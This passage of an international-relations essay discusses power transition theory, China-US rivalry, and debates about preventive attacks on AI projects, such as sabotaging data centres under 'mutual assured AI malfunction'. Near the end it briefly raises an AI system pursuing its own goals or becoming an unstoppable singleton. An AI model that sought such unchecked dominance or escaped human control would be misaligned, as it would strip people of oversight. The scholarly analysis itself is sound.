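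Monteiro supports his argument with figures for wars between states. A great-power year is one great power in one year, so two great powers over ten years make 20. The last row instead gives his count of wars divided by the number of calendar years.

| | 1816–1945 | 1946–1989 | 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great powers** | Up to eight | Two | One |
| **Great-power years at war** | 143 of 791 (18%) | 14 of 88 (16%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
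| **Wars involving a great power** | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| **Wars per great-power year** | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| **Wars per calendar year** | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

By Monteiro's measures, the unipolar period is by far the most warlike. Its 22 years account for less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's years at war. However, more wars involving a great power began per calendar year before 1945 than after 1990. Monteiro's figures are good evidence that a sole great power fights often, but weaker evidence that unipolarity makes war more common worldwide.

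The 59% figure also depends on when a war is considered over. Eleven of the 13 war years come from Afghanistan, from 2001 to 2011, and the Iraq war overlapped with them. In both countries the United States quickly overthrew the government and then fought insurgents on behalf of a new one. If we count only the years in which it fought another government, 4 of the 22 years remain (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), or 18%, the same share as before 1945. Monteiro could fairly reply that the insurgencies would not have happened without the invasions.

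Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, called unipolarity the most peaceful system ever and dismissed Monteiro's measures as a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". He attributed well over 90% of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 to those two counterinsurgencies, which a theory about relations between states does not easily explain. He also doubted that weak states had been safer when they could find patrons, since Soviet and American support had made many regional wars deadlier. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, also found the unipolar period more peaceful than theorists had predicted.

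Wohlforth also conceded two gaps in his 1999 argument. Its explanation of peace among the major powers depended on assuming that the United States would choose to stay involved, and it said little about wars with weaker states. He and Monteiro are partly answering different questions. Monteiro is more convincing about how often the leading power fights, and Wohlforth was right that the world as a whole had suffered relatively little war up to 2012.

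Later events have weakened the second judgement. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Russia's invasion of Ukraine alone has killed or wounded well over a million people. But most of the 61 were civil wars with no obvious connection to the number of great powers, and some scholars think unipolarity had ended by 2024.

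### Is the world still unipolar?

Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would emerge between 2000 and 2010, and argued again in 2006 that American primacy would not last. Wohlforth had written that no state was likely to match the United States in any of the underlying elements of power "for many decades". His forecast was too confident, because China's economy overtook the American economy at purchasing power parity within about 15 years of it, although Layne's dates were too early.

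Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, accept that the American lead has shrunk over twenty years and now call the world partially unipolar, with the United States still clearly ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else. A reply from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, agrees that the United States is the most powerful state but argues that Brooks and Wohlforth's own indicators are evidence against unipolarity. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, argues that the system has already changed.

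Scholars disagree about whether the world is still unipolar mainly because they define a pole differently. If a second pole must be able to project force around the world as the United States can, there is still only one pole. If it only has to be too strong for the leader to coerce and dominant over every state except the leader, China probably qualifies. Scholars called the Cold War bipolar although the Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, and China's economy is larger relative to the American one than the Soviet economy ever was. By that precedent, the world in 2026 is better described as bipolar.

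A return to two poles would fit Waltz's prediction that unipolarity could not last, but it would fit his explanation less well. China did build up its forces, which is internal balancing. It could afford to because its economy had grown for decades while it traded heavily with the United States, much as Organski would expect. External balancing, through alliances, has been weaker. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in 2024, but Russia and China have no such treaty.

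### A leading power that changes the rules

Wohlforth argued that a unipolar world would be peaceful, but he assumed that the leading power would defend the existing order. Monteiro points out that it may instead revise the order in its favour, or withdraw and leave other regions to their own rivalries. He expects withdrawal to keep the leading power out of war but allow more fighting between other states. If the leading power revises the order, he expects it to fight weak states that refuse its demands.

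Since January 2025, the United States has been openly revising the international order, imposing high tariffs on allies as well as rivals and intervening repeatedly abroad. *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), by the realist Stephen Walt, describes a strategy of using America's position to extract gains from friends and adversaries alike. Aydıntaşbaş, Hass and colleagues, in *Who(se) rules?* (2026), note that states were already renegotiating who makes decisions in the multilateral order well before 2025. Brands, in *Three Scenarios for a Post-Trump World* (2026), describes three possible futures, including an anarchic one with a predatory United States.

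Walt has long argued that states balance against threats rather than power alone, and that aggressive intentions make a strong state more threatening. If so, American demands should produce more resistance than American strength did. So far the response has been mixed. China answered the 2025 tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry needs, and won a truce. The European Union accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports. Europe depends on American protection against Russia, so it has much more to lose from open resistance than China does.

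European rearmament is harder to interpret. In 2025 the NATO allies agreed to raise spending on defence and related security to 5% of GDP by 2035. They appear to be complying with President Trump's demand, but stronger European armies would also make them less dependent on the United States. The spending total will be weaker evidence than whether they buy American weapons or build their own, and whether they can fight without American command and intelligence. Such changes take time. France and Russia did not ally against Germany until 1894, 23 years after German unification.

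## China and the United States

China is the only state that might soon match the United States, and the four theories disagree about when that would be dangerous and who would attack. Balance-of-power theorists fear that China will try to dominate Asia. They expect the United States, Japan, India and others to form a coalition against it, and they expect war if that coalition looks weak or divided. The most likely place for that war is Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Balance-of-power theorists who also think equal power keeps the peace would be reassured if the two sides were evenly matched.

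Organski's followers expect a dissatisfied China to start the war around the time it catches up with the United States. Gilpin's theory predicts growing strain while Asia's alliances and the world's trade rules reflect an American lead that has shrunk, but it does not specify who would start a war or when. Copeland would expect the United States, still the strongest military power, to start the war if its leaders came to see their country's decline as deep and inevitable. He would expect hard-line policies first, and the American limits on selling advanced computer chips to China, in force since 2022, look like such a policy.

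### How close is China?

None of these predictions can be dated without choosing a measure of power. Besides GDP and the CINC score, one candidate is a "net" measure that the political scientist Michael Beckley proposed in *The Power of Nations* (2018). A poor country with a huge population may produce a great deal but use most of it to feed, police and govern its own people. Beckley therefore multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which marks such countries down. With the IMF figures for 2025 that Statistics Times lists, China's net power as a share of America's is

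At market exchange rates: 0.63 × 0.154 = 0.10

At purchasing power parity: 1.33 × 0.325 = 0.43

In the table below, the market-rate GDP figure uses IMF projections for 2026 from EurAsian Times (2026), and the purchasing-power figure uses World Bank data from DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*. The CINC scores come from the 2021 data release, which covers years through 2016.

| Measure | China as a share of the United States | Has China overtaken? | Trend since about 2021 |
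|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, market rates (2026) | 64% | No | Down from about 75% |
| GDP, purchasing power parity (2025) | 134% | Yes, in the mid-2010s | Up |
| CINC score (2016) | About 170% | Yes, in the mid-1990s | Not covered |
| Net measure, market rates (2025) | 10% | No | Down from about 13% |
| Net measure, purchasing power parity (2025) | 43% | No | Up |

If parity begins when the smaller economy reaches 80% of the size of the larger, then at market exchange rates the dangerous period is still ahead. At purchasing power parity, the American economy is now 75% of the size of China's, so the two countries have already passed through parity without a war. By the net measure, they are still far from parity.

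Whether to compare the two economies at purchasing power parity or at market exchange rates depends on the kind of power being measured. China pays its soldiers and builds its warships at Chinese prices, so purchasing power parity is the better guide to the forces it can raise at home. Market rates better indicate what it can buy or lend abroad, or withhold through sanctions. Neither measure accounts for geography, which matters a great deal in a war over Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese mainland and thousands of miles from the American mainland.

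The fall at market rates since 2021 also overstates China's relative decline. Emont (2026), in *Beijing's Big Problem*, attributes it to falling prices in China and a weak currency, at a time when the country was producing more goods than ever. The investment firm DoubleLine estimates that real growth alone would have raised China's ratio by about 5.5 percentage points since 2022. Setser (2026), in *The World Should Not Ignore China's Undervalued Currency*, calculates that the renminbi is undervalued by roughly 20% by the IMF's method, and by 30 to 35% after correcting China's trade and investment figures. With no change in China's material capabilities, a 20% rise in the currency would lift the ratio from 64% to 77%, and a 30% rise would lift it to about 84%, past the threshold for parity.

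But China's real growth may be slower than its government reports. The official growth figure for 2025 was 5%, but Rhodium Group's *China’s Economy* puts growth that year below 3%. China would reach 80% of American output in about seven and a half years at 5% growth, but in 22 years at 3%, if the United States grew by 2% a year and relative prices and the exchange rate didn't change. EconoTimes' *Commerzbank Analyst Expects Gradual Yuan Gains as Exports Support Growth* (2026) reports that China's economy grew 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, and that exports rose 16.4% over the first nine months but fixed investment fell 7.2%.

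### Allison's sixteen cases

Allison's forecast of the "Thucydides Trap" relies on historians instead of a particular measure of power. His project at Harvard's Belfer Center looked for every case since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. It found 16, and 12 of them ended in war.

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers read broad histories, noted the rivalries they described, and checked them against the leading accounts of each case. Where accounts conflicted, they followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They counted a case as a war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people in a year. They acknowledged that there is no agreed way to measure national power. They argued that selection bias was not a problem because they had tried to include every case rather than a sample.

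That defence works only if the histories cover peaceful transitions as reliably as violent ones, which is unlikely. If the project missed eight peaceful cases, the share ending in war would fall from 75% to 50%. The list also lacks a comparison group. European great powers fought each other about once a decade whether or not one was overtaking another. Some of the cases are also very long. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* treats the Habsburg-Ottoman rivalry as a single case, with wars from 1526 to 1699. Two neighbouring empires would probably have fought at some point in 173 years, whichever was rising.

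The cases also do not show whether the ruling or the rising power attacks. In the 1520s France, the ruling power, pushed its allies to invade Habsburg lands, while in 1630 Sweden, the rising power, invaded Germany. Copeland could cite the first case as support and Organski the second.

Sixteen cases is also a very small sample. Even if the cases were independent and perfectly chosen, the true rate of war could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 93%. Both cases that began after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, stayed peaceful. Hanania adds in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison leaves out other causes of war. A replication group at New York University objects that the project never formally defined "rising" and "ruling".

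Steve Chan's *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020) is a fuller attack on both Allison and power transition theory. Chan argues that Allison reduces Thucydides to a single cause and neglects leaders' choices. He also notes that Germany attacked a weaker Soviet Union in 1941 and Japan attacked a stronger United States, so the balance between two states does not seem to determine whether they fight. His most practical worry is that treating war as the normal result of a transition could help bring it about. Leaders pay attention to the idea. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, China's leader, Xi Jinping, and members of his team have discussed with Allison how to escape the trap.

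Levy reviewed Chan's book in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020) and called it the most thorough critique of Allison to date. He agreed that Allison wrongly presents the First World War as mainly an Anglo-German struggle, but thought Chan was too quick to apply the same objections to power transition theory. The United States overtook Britain peacefully, which contradicts Allison, but Organski's followers can say that the United States was satisfied with the existing international order. Levy also rejected Chan's claim that the American overtaking of Britain was the only clear transition in history, since England replaced the Netherlands as the leading naval and commercial power after a series of wars.

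As Levy points out, Allison and most transition theorists fail to separate regional from global contests. If China wants to lead Asia, the closest precedent may be Germany's bid to dominate the European continent, which Britain resisted because it feared what would follow. If China wants to replace the United States in setting global rules, Organski's theory applies more directly. China could also seek to lead Asia while being fairly satisfied with the global order.

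### What China wants changed

In his 2020 book, Chan again judged the United States more revisionist than China, and he recommended American concessions, including less support for Taiwan. Two other reviewers in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues disagreed with him about China. Ja Ian Chong pointed to its economic pressure on South Korea and Australia and its harassment of Southeast Asian vessels, while Tadeusz Kugler pointed to its naval and nuclear build-up. Chong also doubted that membership of international organisations proves much about whether a state is revisionist, since a state can join them to change their agendas or block their decisions.

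More recent evidence suggests that China is satisfied with some parts of the order and not others. It does very well out of world trade. CSIS's *Unpacking China's GDP*, last updated in March 2026, reports a record trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025, and net exports supplied almost a third of that year's growth. Starting a war that closed the sea lanes would put this at risk. China also wants more say over the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Economy* describes its efforts to set global trade rules and technical standards, and to use antitrust and intellectual property law to help Chinese firms expand abroad. In Cooley, Nexon and Ward's terms, this looks more reformist than revolutionary.

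Taiwan is a different case, because China has never renounced the use of force against it and held large military exercises around the island in December 2025. Sample's finding that territorial claims produce the most severe dissatisfaction suggests that this dispute matters more than China's general view of the international order. Most of the usual indicators of dissatisfaction, such as China's alliances and borrowing costs, would not capture the dispute because they have little to do with Taiwan's status.

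Relations in 2026 have involved hard bargaining as well as hostility. Al Majalla's *There's no need to fear China's economy* describes trade talks on 14 May in which the United States wanted a longer reprieve from Chinese controls on rare-earth exports, and might have had to relax its technology controls or dilute its support for Taiwan in return. Organski's followers could welcome concessions that give a rising state more reason to value the international order. But China's leverage came from its control of a few minerals, which none of the measures in the table captures. A concession over Taiwan could also shift military power in the western Pacific toward China, which might make its next demand harder to refuse.

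Xi is widely reported to believe that the East is rising and the West is declining. If he does, the bargaining models imply that he should wait, because China could get better terms later.

### A rising power or a peaking one?

Hal Brands and Beckley think China has less time than that. In *Danger Zone* (2022) they argue that the most dangerous challenger is one whose prospects worsen after a rapid rise. Its ambitions and armed forces have grown with its economy, and as growth slows and rivals move to contain it, it may try to seize what it can before the opportunity passes. They see China in this position because its population is ageing and shrinking, its debts are high, and its neighbours are arming. They put the greatest danger in the 2020s, before new American and Taiwanese weapons arrive in large numbers.

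In this argument, China starts the war, as the challenger does in Organski's theory, but it acts out of fear of decline, as Copeland's attackers do. China needs only enough military strength to win near its own coast, whereas Copeland's typical attacker is the strongest military power. A standard transition theorist could conclude that the danger receded when China's GDP slipped from 75% to 64% of America's, while Brands and Beckley would see the same decline as a reason for greater alarm.

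Their critics dispute both the forecast and the history behind it. China may not be peaking, since its real output and exports are still growing, and Xi's talk of a rising East suggests he does not think it is. Germany before 1914 is one of the main precedents for the forecast, but its economy was growing as fast as ever, and its generals feared Russia, not a slowdown at home. MacDonald and Parent's finding that most declining powers cut back also counts against a general rule, although their cases were not chosen for having risen unusually fast beforehand.

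In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel studied China's 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that it had offered compromises in 17. It tended to compromise when its government faced unrest at home, the opposite of what one would expect if domestic trouble made it more aggressive abroad. But it was more likely to use force when its position in a dispute was getting worse. On this evidence, slower growth alone would not make China attack Taiwan, but a belief that it was permanently losing the chance to gain control of the island might, even if its economy was booming.

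A familiar objection to the standard theory is that a China expecting to overtake the United States would do better to wait. Brands and Beckley explain why it might not wait, but their argument is more convincing as a warning about Taiwan than as a general law about slowing economies. Both approaches also have to explain why a government would accept the risk of nuclear war, a risk Germany did not face in 1914 or 1939.

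### AI and the sources of national power

Forecasts of a peak in Chinese power assume that an ageing workforce and heavy debts will hold China back, but artificial intelligence could change that. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, posted in August 2026, argues that scholars have mostly treated AI as a separate capability or a matter for particular sectors. It proposes treating AI as something that affects the demographic, economic and political sources of power. These sources correspond to the three terms that Organski's followers multiply to measure power: population, output per head and political capacity.

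AI could raise output by making workers more productive and speeding up research. It could also do work that a country no longer has enough people to do, which would help China more than a country with a growing workforce. It could increase political capacity by helping a government find tax evaders, run its administration and watch its citizens. But it could reduce that capacity if it moved income from wages, which are easy to tax, to profits that companies can shift abroad.

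Because the terms are multiplied together, a 10% gain in each would raise a country's power by a third. But its relative position improves only if it gains more than its rival. If China grows at 5% a year and the United States at 2%, China will reach 80% of American output in about seven and a half years. If AI added two percentage points a year to growth in both countries, that time would hardly change. If AI raised growth only in the United States, China would need almost 23 years, and if it raised growth only in China, four and a half.

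How widely each country uses AI may therefore matter as much as who invents the best system. Fortune (2026) reports that China's 2026–2030 plan aims to build AI into manufacturing and raise the digital economy from 10.5% to 12.5% of GDP.

The paper's proposal is conceptual and will be difficult to test. A machine that replaces a worker already shows up as higher output per head, so counting it again as extra labour would exaggerate its effect. AI may also make some services so cheap that a country can do much more while its measured GDP barely rises, as happened with Chinese factory goods when their prices fell. The formula suits gains that build up over years, but it is little help in assessing an AI breakthrough that shifted military power within months.

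## Would rivals attack a state close to dominating AI?

Some researchers think rivals would attack a state on the verge of an AI breakthrough. They usually mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Superintelligence might give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A rival that expected this would have a strong reason to stop the project.

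### The argument for expecting an attack

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In reply, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind such a race, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. On those assumptions, Chinese and Russian leaders can see the danger of coming second as clearly as American leaders can, and would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the programme succeeded.

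Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive advantage. The military gain has to come suddenly, because other states could keep up with a gradual one. It also has to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities is not at that rival's mercy. They think an attacker might choose cyberattacks or a limited strike and hope that the United States would not answer with all-out nuclear war.

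They also say rivals might hold back if they did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project, or believed they could still win the race. A close race could therefore be safer than a lopsided one, which is the opposite of what Organski would expect from two states near parity.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack as a deterrent, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would know that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would lead its rivals to sabotage the project. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the expected methods are cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

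Mutual assured destruction, which MAIM's name echoes, deters an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation afterwards. Under MAIM, a state would instead disrupt a dangerous project before its rival could finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

Both arguments hold only if a decisive advantage is possible, rivals recognise it while they can still act, and an attack has a good enough chance of working to justify its risks.

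### Nuclear deterrence after AGI

James Fearon, whose work on bargaining explains why power shifts can cause war, doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. He argues in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state could escape nuclear deterrence only if its AGI could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a single strike or stop nearly every weapon fired in return.

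A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon does not see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender could also add decoys, move its forces at random and isolate its command systems from outside networks. Even if a state had a near-perfect missile defence, a determined opponent could turn to weapons that bypass it. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

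Fearon uses North Korea to show how little economic size matters against a nuclear-armed state. Its population is 2% of China's and 7% of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. It would be just as dangerous for an invader whose economy AGI had made many times larger. He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which states bid by accepting more risk. A weaker state that cares more about the stakes may outbid a stronger one.

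If Fearon is right, a state can survive coming second, and most of the reason for a preventive attack disappears. He allows that AGI could help a state take territory that its opponent considers less than vital. For example, it might help China disable American forces near Taiwan early in a war. A government could fear such a loss even if its nuclear deterrent was secure.

His argument works best against specific proposals for defeating nuclear forces, and is less reassuring about a superintelligence that might find a method nobody has thought of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They suggest that people judging what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

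Fearon had anticipated this objection. He argues that if anyone may imagine any capability that the laws of physics allow, no policy offers protection. Racing would also make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. His argument is a good reason not to plan around unlimited powers, but it does not show how likely an unforeseen method is. Rendall and colleagues add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

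### Seeing the breakthrough coming

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than its actual capabilities. He also questions whether China would want to stop an American project. Its leaders might prefer to let the United States make the breakthrough, then copy it and put it to better use. An attack would then interrupt the research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that the American government could control AGI that a private company had built.

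The small gap between the two countries makes this strategy plausible. The research group Epoch AI estimated the American lead in frontier models at a matter of months in 2026. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had already cited a similar gap as a reason to doubt that either country could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help, would change everything. If it made the leader's research ten times as fast, a six-month head start would produce five years of progress at the old pace.

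Today's gap between released models is good evidence of how quickly China can follow while people still direct the research, but much weaker evidence for a period when they no longer do. It also leaves out whatever companies and governments keep to themselves.

Rivals would also need time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja treat fully automated AI research as the clearest sign that sabotage is justified. David Abecassis objected that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks. They replied that most projections put the gap at months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier warning signs if necessary. But earlier signs would be weaker evidence that the project is dangerous. The argument holds only if power shifts too suddenly for rivals to match but slowly enough for them to notice and interrupt, which is a fairly narrow range of cases.

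Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in the 2025 volume about whether a shorter race would help. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which governments must guess how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's concern is close to Debs and Monteiro's finding that suspicion alone can cause a preventive war. But speed would reduce suspicion only if governments also became more open, and a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its progress.

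One reason Rendall and colleagues give for doubting that a preventive war would happen is that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That reason looks weaker in the United States, where President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

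The closest historical parallels are attempts to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American action against Iran.

In 2010, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a study of attacks on nuclear programmes, and serious plans for them, between 1941 and 2000. They found that attacks and plans were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. If the pattern carried over to AI, it would fit an American attack on a Chinese project better than a Chinese attack on an American one, because China is the more autocratic state.

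But unlike China and the United States, Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. More relevant precedents are the strikes on China's nuclear programme that the United States considered before the first Chinese test in October 1964 and the Soviet Union considered in 1969. Both held back, although China was far weaker than it is today. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think this might change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

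AI also differs from nuclear weapons as a target. A bomb requires scarce material that only specialised plants can make, but developers can copy a trained model, and the data centres they use also serve ordinary businesses. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are nevertheless vulnerable, because they depend on enormous data centres that are hard to hide, chips from a fragile supply chain, and companies whose security is often poor.

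In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This showed that states will treat data centres as military targets. The attack is weak evidence that a state would start a war to stop AI development, because Iran was already fighting and neither host country had nuclear weapons.

Attacks on nuclear programmes have often delayed them without resolving the underlying dispute. Iraq expanded its programme in secret after the 1981 attack, and the United States and Iran were in conflict again within a year of the 2025 strikes. A delay could matter more in AI, where the rivals are only months apart. But if an attack set the leader back by a year, the attacker would probably move ahead, and the former leader would then have the same reason to attack.

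An invented example shows how the chance of success and the risk of escalation affect the decision. A government values its present position at 100 and a nuclear war at 0. A successful attack preserves its position, and a failed one leaves its rival's project on course. Either can escalate to nuclear war. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project will succeed if nobody stops it, and suppose that coming second would then be worth 20. If an attack has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of escalation,

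Waiting: 100 − 80*p*

Attacking: 0.9 × (100 − 40*p*)

The government does better by attacking if *p* is above 23%. The table shows this threshold under other assumptions. In its last column, coming second is worth 70 because nuclear deterrence survives.

| Chance the attack works | Chance of nuclear war | *p* needed if second place is worth 20 | *p* needed if second place is worth 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
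| 50% | 10% | 23% | 61% |
| 50% | 30% | 58% | Never worthwhile |
| 20% | 10% | 45% | Never worthwhile |
| 20% | 30% | 85% | Never worthwhile |

A government that expects to be helpless in second place may attack even if the attack might fail and the threat is uncertain, while one that trusts its deterrent would attack only if the threat were likely and the attack seemed safe and likely to work. Fearon's argument is therefore the most important objection, because it lowers the value of attacking even if the rest of the case for attacking is right.

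### The leader or the follower?

MAIM is mainly about a lagging state attacking the leader. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the leader might be more dangerous, because they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They examined three ways pressure to attack could lead to war, and judged war unlikely in absolute terms.

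In their framework, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, the risk depends on four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what losses it would bring, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Clark infers that the risk will be lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because states behind in AI will think they have time to catch up.

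These variables closely resemble those in older work on preventive war. Burdette and Demelash cite Fearon's account of the commitment problem, Levy on the preventive motive, and the models of nuclear proliferation by Debs and Monteiro and by Bas and Coe. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion about monopoly also fits Copeland's theory, which expects the strongest military power to attack when it is about to lose its lead. A state that already has AGI knows roughly what the technology can do and, if it is as powerful as people fear, can attack at less risk than a state without it, which would have to attack a strong opponent based on a forecast.

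The American atomic monopoly is a reason for caution about assuming that the first state with AGI would dominate its rivals. The United States had too few bombs for a decisive attack, and it let the monopoly end without a war. The first state with AGI might have a similar problem. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories and trained forces. A rival might build its own AGI before the leader had turned its monopoly into usable military power.

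In a more recent American proposal, the leading state would also consider an attack. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, urges the US government to study how it might stop China from reaching AGI first. The options include diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China had AGI. Stokes wants officials to work out what intelligence would justify a strike and to weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, said it would be reckless to attack data centres over what China might do with them later.

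The proposal fits Copeland's theory too. But it asks for a feasibility study, and governments prepare for many wars they never fight.

Balance-of-power theory better explains why a follower might attack. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as an effort "to maintain some balance of power", and Katzke and Futerman's security-seeking states resemble Waltz's. One capable state could also disrupt an AI project without a coalition, which balancing states are often slow to form. That state might still wait for another to risk retaliation.

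The debate draws least on Organski, because dissatisfaction with the international order hardly matters in it. Even a satisfied state could attack if it feared losing its independence.

### Sabotage, resilience and restraint

Even if sabotage works, the threat of it may not deter states. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that giving up an AI programme is about as bad for a state as losing it to an attack. A state that expects to lose the programme either way might as well try to finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push states towards less dangerous methods and force them to spend money on protection. Their reply is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it gives less support to the claim that sabotage would prevent a bid for dominance.

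The threat would deter better if a state that stopped could expect its rivals to stop too. Whether that expectation is enough to make a government stop depends on what it wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, even if the other stops. Katzke and Futerman think the race is instead a "trust dilemma", in which both governments' first choice is that neither races, and each races only because it expects the other to. Verification could solve this by showing each side that the other has stopped.

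In the first model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after including the growing risk of misuse or of AI that pursues the wrong goals. In a separate RAND model, incentives also favour speed until governments can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. These models clarify what cooperation would require, but they rest on assumptions about what governments value, so they cannot show which game China and the United States are playing.

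Researchers also disagree about whether states should protect their AI projects. MAIM's supporters warn against some kinds of protection, because rivals could see them as a drastic escalation and because the deterrent depends on projects staying vulnerable. Burdette and Demelash instead recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make an attack less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy based on resilience, so that the United States can withstand attacks on its AI industry and counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

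If superintelligence can give a decisive advantage, protecting a project could help its owner reach dominance safely, and rivals might attack before the protection was complete. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, protection mostly removes a tempting target, so the case for resilience is stronger. Protection would still be expensive and incomplete. Mueller notes that a state has to pay for most defences in advance, and that an attacker can choose whichever weak points remain.

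## Would a dominant AI actor keep the peace?

The race for advanced AI could end with one actor that no rival can stop, whether a state, a company or an AI system pursuing its own goals. Gilpin and Organski would both expect a clear lead to bring peace, at least for a time. But an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could disarm the other great powers at will, which the leading powers they studied could not do.

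*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop would all qualify. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that our civilisation will eventually form one.

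The case for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent states cannot. Arms races are expensive even when they don't end in war, and a singleton would have no rivals to race against. It could also enforce AI safety rules everywhere, whereas competing states fear that rivals will ignore the rules and pull ahead.

### A hegemon that does not need consent

Dario Amodei makes a less sweeping proposal in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Amodei heads Anthropic, a leading AI company that supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. He argues that if the United States and its democratic allies achieved "predominance in powerful AI", they could defend themselves against autocracies and limit how those governments used AI against their own people. To achieve this, he would deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them.

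Amodei had proposed a similar coalition in a 2024 essay, where he hoped its lead might produce an "eternal 1991". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how such a winner might offer to stay out of other countries' affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

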